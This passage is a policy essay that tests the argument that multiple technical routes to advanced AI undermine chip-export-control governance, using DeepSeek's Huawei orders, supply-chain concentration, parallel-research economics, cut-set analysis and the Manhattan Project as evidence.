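# Do many independent routes to advanced AI undermine chokepoint governance?

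## The argument and the supply chain behind it

Chokepoint governance is the attempt to steer a technology by controlling an input that very few suppliers can provide. In artificial intelligence (AI), that input is the advanced chips companies use to train and run large AI systems, along with the machines that make those chips. The United States has restricted exports of such chips to China since 2022, and some researchers want governments to use the same hardware to enforce safety rules on AI developers. A common objection is that advanced AI can be reached by many technical routes, so a government that blocks one only diverts developers to another. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the routes have in common and how much time and money it takes to switch between them.

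DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is trying such a detour. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), it plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT accelerators, AI chips made by the Chinese electronics group Huawei, in a new data centre. Сизов (2026) relays further details from anonymous sources in *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei*. DeepSeek wants the chips for running its models and has no present plan to train new ones on them, although Huawei designed and marketed them for training too. It has tried to train earlier models on Huawei chips but has so far relied on Nvidia, the dominant American chip company, for training. A shortage of components such as high-end memory limits Huawei to hundreds of thousands of 950DTs this year, so the order may take more than a year to fill.

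The scarcity already affects customers. DeepSeek says a lack of high-end computing power limits how many requests its V4-Pro service can handle, according to CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026). Training may follow inference onto Chinese hardware. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority and that Huawei might start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter.

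Training and inference place different demands on hardware. In training, a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on a huge body of examples. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Both consume compute, or computing work, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. A leading training run needs tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. One copy of the finished model may need only a few dozen chips, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which sets out the case for governing AI through hardware. But popular services run many copies, so inference uses most of the total compute. Nvidia once estimated that inference made up 80 to 90%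 of the work.

Developers buy so much compute because training with more of it has produced better models. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's error on its training task falls smoothly and predictably as the model, the data and the training compute grow. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months from 2010 on, a 350-million-fold increase in thirteen years. Computing power per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from developers buying more chips. A company that loses access to new chips therefore falls behind even if it keeps every chip it has.

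### From chip design to data centre

Engineers at companies such as Nvidia design AI chips, laying out billions of transistors using electronic design automation, software that simulates the circuit and turns it into instructions for a factory. Nvidia has no chip factory, so it sends its designs to foundries (companies that make chips for others), mainly TSMC in Taiwan.

The foundry builds the circuit layer by layer on a disc of silicon. For each layer a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the disc with light, and shorter wavelengths draw finer lines. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. A laser strikes droplets of tin to produce the light, and less than 1% of the energy from the source reaches the silicon, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies,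 a think tank in Washington. EUV took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and a foundry can push them further by splitting one fine pattern into several coarser exposures. SMIC, China's leading foundry, reached the "7-nanometre" generation that way in 2022, beyond what experts had thought possible. (The nanometre figures are generation names and no longer measure anything on the chip.)

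A fast processor sits idle if data reaches it too slowly. AI chips therefore carry high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. In the packaging step, a manufacturer mounts the processor and memory on a common base with thousands of fine connections. Server makers then build the packaged chips into machines, and data-centre operators link thousands of these machines and supply the power and cooling. Most AI developers rent this capacity from a cloud company.

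| Step | Main suppliers at the leading edge | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | Three firms lead |
| Processor design | Nvidia, ahead of AMD, Google and others | Nvidia: over 90% of data-centre graphics processors |
| EUV lithography | ASML | One supplier |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung | About 90% and 10% of contract production at 10 nanometres and below |
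| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Three firms make nearly all |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ahead of several smaller rivals | One firm leads |
| Cloud data centres outside China | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | A few large providers |

The market shares for design and fabrication come from Sastry and colleagues and date from 2020 to 2023, so they are better evidence of how narrow the chain was when the controls began than of how narrow it is in late 2026. The chain already looks different inside China, where domestic suppliers exist but have little spare capacity. Nvidia had 55% of the Chinese market for AI chips in 2025, according to an analyst's estimate reported in *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). The same article reports that SMIC is running at 98% of its capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek are waiting more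 than a year for the latest chips.

A shortage at one step in the chain also limits all the others. Huawei designs its own processors and does not need Nvidia's permission to make a 950DT, but it still needs memory, and the supply of memory limits its output.

### Why compute is easier to control than data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute a good handle for governments.

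Compute is detectable because large AI systems need large buildings and a great deal of electricity. The paper gives the example of a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A server with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the 2,500 servers draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can usually detect a site of that kind, and few people can build one without permits and a grid connection. Detection is not certain, because an operator could build underground, and CSIS suggests that China might place clusters beside aluminium smelters, where the power use would not stand out. An inspector who finds the building still learns little about which computations run inside it.

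Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it. A manufacturer can refuse a sale, and a cloud company can cut off a customer. Two users also cannot use the same capacity at the same time. Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations per second each one performs and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated, which makes the other properties easier to use. A government that wants to know where advanced chips go, or to stop them going somewhere, needs the cooperation of only a handful of companies.

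Data and algorithms differ from chips because anyone can copy them at almost no cost once they are published. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties, but they rate algorithms low on detectability and excludability, and data low on detectability and supply-chain concentration. A trained model is also easy to copy if its developer releases the weights or a thief takes them, so chip controls are much stronger before a model exists than after.

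Several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in how governments regulate its competitors, and they admit that this gives readers reason to doubt the paper's neutrality. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call such suspicion healthy in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a shorter summary of the paper. The paper's narrow scope matters more here. It covers only deep learning, the kind of AI based on large neural networks, and the authors concede in a footnote that this tilts the analysis towards finding compute important, because other techniques use far less of it. They defend the choice by pointing to deep learning's dominance, which is reasonable as a description of the present. But the claim that there are many routes to advanced AI is about what developers would do if chips became hard to get, and the four properties of compute are not enough to determine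 that.

### The objection in steps

Critics of chip controls seldom write out their argument in full. In the version below, a "route" is a complete combination of hardware, algorithms and data that could produce a given AI capability.

1. Several routes to advanced AI exist.
2. The routes are independent: the failure or denial of one does not make the failure or denial of another more likely.
3. At least one route avoids the controlled input.
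4. A developer who is denied the input can take that route at a bearable cost and delay.
5. Therefore the control fails.

Premises 3 and 4 would be enough by themselves if the critic could name the open route and show what it costs. Usually nobody can, because the alternatives are unfinished, so the critic argues instead that, with so many possibilities, one will surely work. That inference requires the routes to be independent. If ten routes all require the same factory, they protect a developer against losing it no better than one of them would.

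The best-known source for the first premise is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which is about machines or other systems that greatly exceed human intelligence. Its second chapter describes five paths to such systems, which *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online study guide, lists as artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Bostrom argues that having several paths makes it more likely that superintelligence will eventually arrive, and that people can still make progress if one path is blocked.

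This is a weaker claim than the critic of chip controls needs. Bostrom was asking whether humanity would ever reach superintelligence. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article in The Conversation from the same year, he says that several paths should get there "eventually" and that nobody knows which will be first. That could be true even if a chip control held for ten years. His paths also differ from the routes at issue in a debate about chips. Improving human brains would require little from TSMC, but a company that loses its chip supplier can't switch to that path next year. Whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in fine detail and simulating it on a computer, needs powerful hardware.

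Barath Harithas of CSIS makes nearly the whole argument in a recent form. Taking the position of a Chinese planner, he objects to the assumption that China must repeat the West's progress from DUV to EUV machines. He says China could invest where American controls are weak or absent, such as in neuromorphic chips, which imitate the structure of the brain, new materials to replace silicon, and training spread over several data centres. He thinks a breakthrough in algorithms that need less compute is the most likely way to make hardware less important. As precedents, he cites Chinese firms that came to lead in electric cars without having mastered the combustion engine, and Huawei, which grew into a telecommunications giant through internet telephony while older rivals held the market for telephone switches.

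The precedents show that leapfrogging happens, but not how often, because the list omits failures. One of Harithas's own examples is such a failure. In the 1980s, engineers thought optical lithography was near its limit, and IBM and Bell Labs invested heavily in X-rays instead. Optical lithography then improved, and X-ray lithography lost. Harithas uses the story to show that forecasts about chipmaking go wrong, which is fair, but the companies that were wrong were the ones that tried to move away from the established technology.

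His conclusion is also more cautious than a critic of controls might wish. He thinks that in the near term China can gather enough chips to match the largest American training clusters, which had about 100,000 processors when he wrote. He expects the patchwork to "hit a wall in the long run", when a single leading model takes millions. He regards a surprise bypass as the real danger, but allows that China may instead bet on the wrong technologies. His paper therefore supplies candidates for premise 3, but he does not estimate the cost or delay that premise 4 requires or consider whether the candidates would fail together.

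### Bypass and leakage

Harithas's near-term patchwork includes both smuggled and Chinese chips, which are different kinds of evidence about whether controls work. Smuggling chips and renting them abroad are both leakage, which means obtaining the controlled input despite the control. Using Chinese chips is bypass, which means reaching the goal without that input.

Chinese firms have obtained a lot of computing power despite the restrictions. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At the power draw of the H100 servers described above, that would be roughly 1.2 million chips, or fewer if many of them are newer models that use more electricity. Renting is the other large channel. Overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms, according to an estimate in Kok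 and colleagues. Before new American rules restricted such rentals in November 2026, one think tank had expected this overseas capacity to nearly triple within a year.

None of this supports the claim that there are many routes to advanced AI. A company that smuggles Nvidia chips is on the same route as its American rivals and has paid more for the chips. If anything, the trade suggests that the available substitutes compare badly. Buyers who rely on leakage are also exposed, because the government that controls the input can tighten enforcement. After the November rules, Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, warned that the next generation of its AI model could take longer to develop.

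Tighter enforcement does nothing against a true bypass and may encourage one. Experts cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the latest restrictions to limit access in the short term and to give Beijing another reason to speed up its own chip development. DeepSeek's order from Huawei is only a partial bypass. It avoids Nvidia's processors but still requires advanced memory and scarce factory capacity, and so far it does not cover training.

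### Two goals that the objection confuses

The word "fails" in the conclusion is ambiguous, because a denied developer may want either to reach a fixed level of capability, such as a model that can find serious flaws in software, or to keep up with the leader, whose models keep improving. A control can fail to prevent the first and still prevent the second.

A small calculation shows how. Suppose that the leader's training compute doubles every *d* months, and that a denied developer always has 1/*r* of the leader's compute, with equally good algorithms and data. The developer then reaches any scale that the leader has reached after a lag of

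lag = *d* × log₂(*r*).

At the six-month doubling time that Sastry and colleagues report, a developer with a quarter of the leader's compute is two doublings, or 12 months, behind. The denied developer reaches each fixed level of capability a year after the leader and never catches up. Better algorithms would make those levels reachable sooner, but the leader would stay ahead if it used the same algorithms.

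Heim and colleagues describe the same distinction in terms of absolute and relative capabilities. They write that progress in algorithms and hardware keeps lowering the compute needed to reach any given level of capability, which weakens control over that level. But as long as more compute produces better models, the most capable ones will probably come from a small number of developers whom governments can regulate through their hardware. Some absolute capabilities were never within reach of compute controls. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. If a specialised model trained with that much compute were dangerous, a limit low enough to stop it would also stop many harmless models.

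The CSIS paper switches between the two goals. Harithas first compares AI with nuclear deterrence, where a country needs enough weapons to deter its rival, not as many as its rival has. By his figures, China could reach that fixed level. He projected that China would have 4.6 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025, against 14.3 million in the United States, and a single laboratory needs only a small part of such a stock. A few paragraphs later, his test is whether China can meet a minimum that rises to millions of chips per model, which is a matter of keeping up. Export controls look futile under the first test and strong under the second, although the facts about chips are the same.

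## Parallel research and the inputs that routes share

Economists worked out in the 1950s and 1960s when it is worth pursuing the same invention along several paths at once. Their results are the best support for the critic's inference that one of many routes to advanced AI will surely work, but they also show how much that inference depends on the routes being independent.

Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969), in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, contrast parallel and sequential research. In a parallel strategy, a manager pursues two or more distinct approaches to one task at the same time, and only one needs to succeed. In a sequential strategy, the manager starts with the approach that looks best and tries another only if it fails. Parallel work costs more at the start, but it gives the manager better information, keeps options open and provides some protection against a bad outcome.

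Much of the early work came from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. RAND's economists thought the Air Force committed to single designs too early. *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (Klein, 1962) reports on six fighter projects in which the manufacturers had designed each airframe around a particular engine. Four of the planes ended up with different engines, three with different electronics, and five of the airframes needed extensive changes. In a larger group of 24 weapon projects, only three kept the engine the planners first chose. Developers evidently replace important inputs often, which supports the critic's argument, but in these projects nobody was trying to keep the other engines from them.

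Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, used a mathematical model and found the case for parallel paths clearest when the technical advance is large, when nobody knows which alternative is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Only some of the possible routes to advanced AI meet the last condition. A developer can test a new training method on a small model for a fraction of what a leading model costs, but there is no comparably cheap way to test a new kind of chip factory.

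### Nelson's fighter aircraft

Nelson later illustrated the argument with a hypothetical fighter-aircraft project, which Scherer (2011) reworks in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. An air force wants one successful fighter and does not know which design will turn out well. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. With probability 0.4, the test reveals a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. With probability 0.6, it reveals a poor design, which the air force can still finish for another $100 million and 50 months.

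An air force that builds one prototype should therefore expect to pay 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million and to wait 20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 58 months. If it builds two, it has to finish a poor design only when both are poor, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The second prototype costs another $10 million, but because a good design is more likely, the expected total cost falls to $88 million and the expected time to 50.8 months.

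Scherer objects that Nelson compared only different numbers of simultaneous prototypes, when the air force could also build them one at a time. It would test one, go ahead if the design was good, and otherwise drop it and test another, accepting whatever the third test revealed. That plan costs less than any of the parallel ones but takes longer.

| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
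| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two in parallel | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three in parallel | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three in series | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

Parallel paths are thus mainly a way to save time. Nelson assumed that the air force would pay $1 million to save a month, and on that assumption three parallel prototypes are best. More generally, RAND's research found that the benefit of additional paths fell quickly after three or four, according to Lenfle's *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (2011).

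All these figures assume that each prototype succeeds or fails independently. Suppose two prototypes use the same engine, and the engine alone determines whether a design is good. Then either both designs are good or both are poor, so the air force learns nothing from the second test. In that case, building two prototypes costs $100 million and takes 58 months, which is worse than building one.

More generally, Scherer finds that a developer should fund more paths when success is worth more and when each path is less likely to succeed. In one set of his calculations, each experiment costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and success brings in $25,000 a year. A developer who runs every experiment in the first year does best with 108, which give a 66% chance of at least one success. A developer who spreads the experiments over four years and stops at the first success should plan for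 up to 264. This raises the chance of success to 93% and the expected development time from one year to 1.92 years.

Parallel research can help the critic's case because trying many unlikely ideas can give a good chance of success, and nobody has to say in advance which idea will work. But someone has to pay for the experiments. Scherer found no profitable strategy when each experiment had a 1% chance of success and success was worth $7,500 a year or less.

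### The chance that at least one route works

Scherer's percentages come from a short formula. If each of *n* routes works with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Therefore

P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The critic is confident because the chance that at least one route works rises quickly with the number of routes. If *p* = 0.3, a number chosen only for illustration, that chance is 0.30 with one route, 0.83 with five and 0.999 with twenty.

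Now suppose that all the routes need the same input, such as chips from one factory, and that the developer can get it with probability *s*. Without the input every route fails. With it, the routes succeed or fail independently, as before. The chance becomes

P(at least one works) = *s*[1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ].

The expression in square brackets can never exceed 1, so the whole expression can never exceed *s*, however many routes there are. The table shows this with illustrative numbers. Its last two rows add one route that does not use the shared input and has only a 0.1 chance of working.

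| Routes | *s* = 1 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sharing the input | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 5 sharing the input | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 20 sharing the input | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 sharing the input, 1 outside | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| 20 sharing the input, 1 outside | 0.999 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

The one route that does not need the shared input is a poor one. It is hardly worth funding if that input is certain to be available, but if the input is unavailable, it is worth more than the other twenty routes combined.

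Even with the correct probability for each route, a critic who treated routes that share an input as independent would overestimate the chance that at least one works. At *s* = 0.5, each route works with probability 0.15. The formula for independent routes would then give 0.56 for five routes and 0.96 for twenty, but the true figures are 0.42 and 0.50. The error grows with the number of routes.

Leakage raises *s*, which improves the prospects of every route that uses the input. Bypass depends instead on the outside route, whose value stays at 0.1 when *s* falls.

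The formulas are crude. They treat an input as either available or unavailable, whereas real controls often make it scarce or expensive. They also hold *p* fixed as *n* grows, although a developer who divides a limited budget and staff among twenty projects will do each less well than one who concentrates on five. Finally, they leave out time, although controls usually work by delaying developers.

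### Correlation without an obvious shared input

Routes can also fail together because the people working on them think alike. Scherer simulated research projects as darts thrown at random at a board with 100 different payoffs, where a second hit on the same payoff adds nothing. Even with independent throws, about 36 of every 100 were duplicates. He warns that an organisation that launches many projects but favours certain broad approaches will get more duplicates and a lower average return.

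Competition between organisations does not fix this. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, criticise earlier models for assuming that the risks of different projects are independent. In their model, two rival teams compete for a prize that goes entirely to the winner, and unusual projects cost more. An unusual project benefits society by making it more likely that one team will succeed where the other fails. But the team paying for it does not count its rival's improved chances as a gain, so both teams choose projects that are more alike than is best for society.

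Their special case with only two outcomes, success and failure, shows what similarity costs. If two projects each succeed with probability *p* and their outcomes have correlation ρ, the chance that at least one succeeds is

2*p* − *p*² − ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

If two projects each have a probability *p* = 0.3 of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.51 when their outcomes are independent (correlation ρ = 0), 0.405 at ρ = 0.5, and 0.30 at ρ = 1, where the second project adds nothing. Companies that compete for the same prize tend to use similar methods and buy similar chips, so the number of AI companies is a poor measure of the number of independent routes.

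Two points support the critic. First, Dasgupta and Maskin observe that the correlation between approaches can be negative. If exactly one approach to a problem is right and nobody knows which, the failure of one makes the others more likely to succeed, so trying several is more likely to produce a success than the formula for independent routes implies. Second, the correlation may change after a government imposes a control. Rival companies cluster around the standard chip partly because it is the cheapest way to work. If a control denies some of them that chip, unusual projects become cheaper by comparison. The similarity of AI developers before a control is therefore weak evidence of how similar they will be after it.

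### Cut sets

Listing what each route needs and looking for overlaps is easier than estimating *p* for an unfinished technology, which nobody can do with much confidence. A cut set is a set of inputs whose denial blocks every route, and the smallest one measures how much a government has to control.

Consider a deliberately simplified AI industry with three routes to enough computing power for a leading model. The example leaves out data and algorithms.

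| Route | Chip design | Factory | Chipmaking tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Design 1 | Leading foundry | Foreign lithography |
| B | Design 2 | Leading foundry | Foreign lithography |
| C | Design 3 | Domestic foundry | Foreign lithography (older) |

Denying Design 1 blocks only route A. Denying the leading foundry blocks routes A and B but leaves route C available. To block all three routes, a government could deny both foundries, all three designs, or the leading foundry together with Design 3. Denying foreign lithography alone would also block all three. The smallest cut set therefore has one member, even though the industry has three chip designs and two foundries.

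Suppose the domestic foundry then learns to work with home-made tools. Foreign lithography alone is no longer a cut set, because route C does not need it. The smallest cut set now has two members, for instance foreign lithography and the domestic foundry, but a foreign government can't shut the domestic foundry, so it can't block every route. The number of inputs in a cut set matters less than who can withhold them. If the home-made tools needed an imported part, the foreign government could block every route again by denying both that part and foreign lithography.

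The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the inputs. "Foreign lithography" in the example covers both EUV machines and the older DUV machines that the domestic foundry relies on. If these count as separate inputs, the smallest cut set has two members even before any home-made tool exists, and a government that restricts only the newest machines leaves route C open. An export ban also stops only new deliveries, so a foundry can keep using the machines it already owns for as long as it can maintain them.

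Whether real alternatives to these chips and tools are good enough to open a route like C is an engineering question. But cut sets clarify what a critic must show, because a new chip design that still needs the leading foundry adds a route without changing the smallest cut set.

### The Manhattan Project

The best-known case of parallel research is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Nelson used it as an example in 1959, and Lenfle later studied how its managers handled their options.

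One of the Manhattan Project's main difficulties was producing enough fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Its managers began with five methods. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) describes them as three paths to uranium and two to plutonium. The official history, Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), counts only four because it treats plutonium production as one process. In May 1942, each of the five methods was expected to cost about $100 million, according to Scherer.

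Expert opinion about the methods kept changing. In 1941 a British committee recommended gaseous diffusion and dismissed plutonium, the centrifuge, thermal diffusion and the electromagnetic method. Scherer writes that gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge were the favourites at the end of that year. Both soon ran into engineering trouble, and by the autumn of 1942 the electromagnetic method was ahead of them. According to Gosling, the executive committee considered putting all its money into that method, until James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the programme's leaders, argued against the idea. Three of the four methods that the British had dismissed eventually contributed to the bombs.

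The managers responded to this uncertainty by pursuing several methods at once. The Department of Energy's *Difficult Choices* recounts that a review in May 1942 found no front-runner and recommended moving all the leading methods towards full production planning. Conant warned that if they discarded some methods early, they might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". General Leslie Groves, who took charge that September, believed that time mattered more than money and that if he had a good method and a promising one, he should build a plant for each.

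Even so, the Manhattan Project did not keep every method. According to the Nuclear Museum, Conant judged the centrifuge the "weakest horse" in October 1942, and its supporters fought for a long time to save it. Groves left it out of the plans for full-scale plants, though the Department of Energy notes that it received limited support until January 1944. Poorer countries later came to prefer the centrifuge.

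In the spring of 1944 the strategy nearly failed. Neither uranium method was producing good enough material, and tests soon showed that the most advanced bomb design would not work with plutonium. Lenfle describes the position as a dead end, because the project had no usable design for plutonium and no usable uranium for the design it had. The managers had many options for each part of the job, but could not combine them into a complete route to a bomb.

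They escaped in ways the early theory had not considered. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bombs, took about two weeks to move most of its resources to a backup design. He also suggested reviving thermal diffusion, which the project had discarded at the start. That method was available only because a physicist working for the Navy had continued to develop it independently. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a thermal diffusion plant. The plant could not produce finished material, but its output could feed the other plants. By April 1945 the managers had arranged the three uranium methods in sequence, each improving the product of the one before.

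Lenfle concludes that managers of parallel research can combine approaches, move resources between them and add new ones, and that earlier writers were wrong to treat it as only a choice among options fixed at the outset. This is a serious point for critics of chip controls. Under the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, thermal diffusion counts as a failure because it could not do the job alone, yet it probably helped save the uranium programme. A developer without access to the best chips could likewise combine weaker domestic chips, some smuggled ones and more efficient algorithms, none of which would be enough by itself.

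The three uranium methods could be combined, however, only because they all made the same product at different levels of enrichment, so one plant could use another's output without a redesign. Chips of different makes may not combine as easily. Running the methods in sequence also reduced the project's redundancy, because trouble at one plant could now slow the output of all three, whereas before it had left the others unaffected.

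The project's routes also shared inputs, but these were plentiful enough that its managers could largely take them for granted. All the methods started from uranium ore. Gosling reports that 1,200 tons of high-grade ore were already in storage on Staten Island, when the projected need up to the middle of 1944 was 150 tons. The thermal diffusion plant drew its electricity from a power station built for gaseous diffusion. Most importantly, every route depended on the same political support and the same American industry. Knowing about several routes was of little use to countries that could not pay for one. Britain had made important theoretical contributions but could not afford a full programme while fighting for survival, and Japan could not keep its research a high priority as shortages grew worse.

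### From choosing projects to blocking them

Nelson and Scherer wrote for a developer who wants one success at a reasonable price. A government that wants to block the developer has to deal with every route. Stopping the most promising project achieves little if the next best is almost as good, but the government can gain a lot by finding an input that all the good projects need.

*On the Complexity of Delaying an Adversary's Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2005) models the blocker's problem as a game. The project is a network of tasks, some of which have to wait for others. The blocker moves first, spending a limited budget to delay particular tasks. The developer sees the delays and replans, if necessary by switching to another technology or paying to speed up other tasks. The blocker tries to push back the earliest date by which the developer can still finish, and success is measured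 in months of delay.

A small invented example shows what follows from that. Suppose a developer has two routes that use the same input and would take 24 and 30 months, and one route without it that would take 48. If a government delays only the 24-month route, the developer switches to the 30-month route and loses six months at most. If the government delays the shared input by 12 months, the developer loses 12 months. If it delays the input by 36 months, the developer takes the outside route and loses 24. In general, when a control delays a shared input by *d* months, the developer loses

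min(*d*, *T*ₒ − *T*ₛ) months,

where *T*ₒ is the time that the fastest outside route would take and *T*ₛ is the time that the fastest route using the input would have taken without the control. (If *T*ₒ is smaller than *T*ₛ, the control has no effect.) Beyond a certain point, a stricter control achieves nothing more, because the outside route sets the limit. Critics of chip controls therefore need evidence that *T*ₒ − *T*ₛ is small. The number of routes does not settle that.

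The shared step can matter in realistic cases too. *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) applied the approach to a published case study with three alternative technologies. All three shared one task, which remained a weak point whatever the blocker's budget. Ordinary software solved the problem in a few minutes on a personal computer.

A blocker's main difficulty is more likely to be a lack of knowledge. The 2005 model assumes that the blocker knows every option the developer has, how long each would take and how the developer will respond. The managers of the Manhattan Project did not know that much about their own programme. They ranked its methods wrongly several times and finally depended on one they had earlier rejected. An outside government that draws up a cut set for another country's AI industry should expect to make at least as many mistakes,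 and some will be omissions of routes that nobody has thought of yet.

The theory of parallel research also assumes that one success ends the contest. That assumption fits a developer who wants to reach a fixed level of capability, but one who wants to keep up with a leader has to succeed again with each new generation of models. With five independent routes that each have a success probability of *p* = 0.3, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.83 for one generation, but only about 0.58 for three generations in a row if each generation is a fresh attempt. The critic's argument is therefore weaker against a control meant to preserve a lead, even when the routes are independent.

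Controls also change how hard the developer looks for other routes. By Scherer's reasoning, trying more paths is justified when success is valued more highly and, up to a point, when each path is less likely to succeed. A government that regards advanced AI as vital to its security will therefore tend to respond to a control by funding more alternatives. A higher cost per attempt has the opposite effect, so the same control could lead a private company to decide that no attempt is worth the price. If the state spends heavily on the outside route, *T*ₒ falls, and the delay becomes shorter than the government that imposed the control could originally count on.

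## What happened when countries were denied a key input

How long a control delays a country depends on how quickly the country can replace the controlled input. Several countries have had to try, mostly in wartime, and economists have drawn some general lessons from their attempts.

### Measuring how well one input replaces another

The usual measure of how easily one input can replace another is the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). When the price of one input rises by 1% relative to another, σ is the percentage by which a factory reduces the ratio of the first input to the second while keeping output the same. If σ is 2, a 10% rise in the relative price reduces that ratio by about 20%.

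When σ is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. A manufacturer that loses half its wheels loses half its output, however many frames it has. When σ is very high, one input can easily replace the other, like coal of the same quality from two mines.

A denied country cares less about prices than about how much it can still produce. A standard formula connects the two:

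output = [*a*X^ρ + (1 − *a*)Z^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here X is the amount of the denied input, Z is the amount of everything else, and *a* is the denied input's share of total cost before the denial. X, Z and output all start at 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes X^*a* × Z^(1−*a*). The table shows how much output remains when the denied input made up 10% of costs and the supply of everything else stays the same.

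| Elasticity σ | Half of the input lost | 90% lost | All lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 50% | 10% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 84% | 21% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 91% | 53% | 0 |
| 1 | 93% | 79% | 0 |
| 2 | 94% | 87% | 81% |

Losing all of the input stops production whenever σ is 1 or less, but losing half of it does little harm unless σ is very close to zero. A control that leaks even slightly can therefore be far weaker than a complete one.

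The elasticity also grows with time. In the first week after deliveries stop, a factory has to work with its existing machines and designs, so σ is close to zero. Within a year engineers can redesign the product, and within ten years a country may be able to build a new industry. If σ rises from 0.25 to 2 over that period, the output of an economy that has lost 90% of the input recovers from 21% to 87% of its former level. Early evidence can therefore make a control look much stronger than it will turn out to be.

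The elasticity describes how easily producers can switch between methods they already know. It does not capture invention, and some of the proposed routes to advanced AI depend on methods that nobody has made to work yet.

### Essential uses and essential goods

The American economist Mancur Olson studied wartime denial in the early 1960s. He thought that planners of blockades and bombing campaigns had in effect assumed that an economy needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so they looked for a commodity whose loss they expected to cripple the rest of the enemy's economy. Olson held instead that there are essential uses but no essential goods, as the economic historian Mark Harrison explains in a column for the economics website VoxEU. A rich country uses almost any commodity for some purposes that matter a great deal and others that matter very little. When supplies fall, it can give up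 the unimportant uses and keep the important ones going.

His main example was food in Britain. Before the Second World War, Britain imported nearly two-thirds of its calories. By 1942, German submarines and a shipping shortage had helped halve food imports from their rate in the first months of the war. Yet calories eaten per person hardly changed, because farmers grew more and people ate more bread and potatoes. Some countries that had been close to self-sufficient fared worse, because they were poorer and had less to give up.

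Olson expected substitution to protect a country mainly when it was wealthy and had lost only part of its supply. This agrees with the table, where an economy with a low σ survives losing half of an input but collapses when it loses all of it.

### German nitrates in the First World War

Armies needed nitrates for explosives, and farmers needed them for fertiliser. Before 1914 almost all natural nitrate came from northern Chile. Germany took 32.9% of Chile's exports in 1913, more than any other country, according to 1914-1918-online's *Nitrate Production in Latin America*. In December 1914 the British navy sank the German squadron that had been blocking shipments from Chile, and Britain gained control of the trade. Germany received none of Chile's exports from 1915 until the end of the war.

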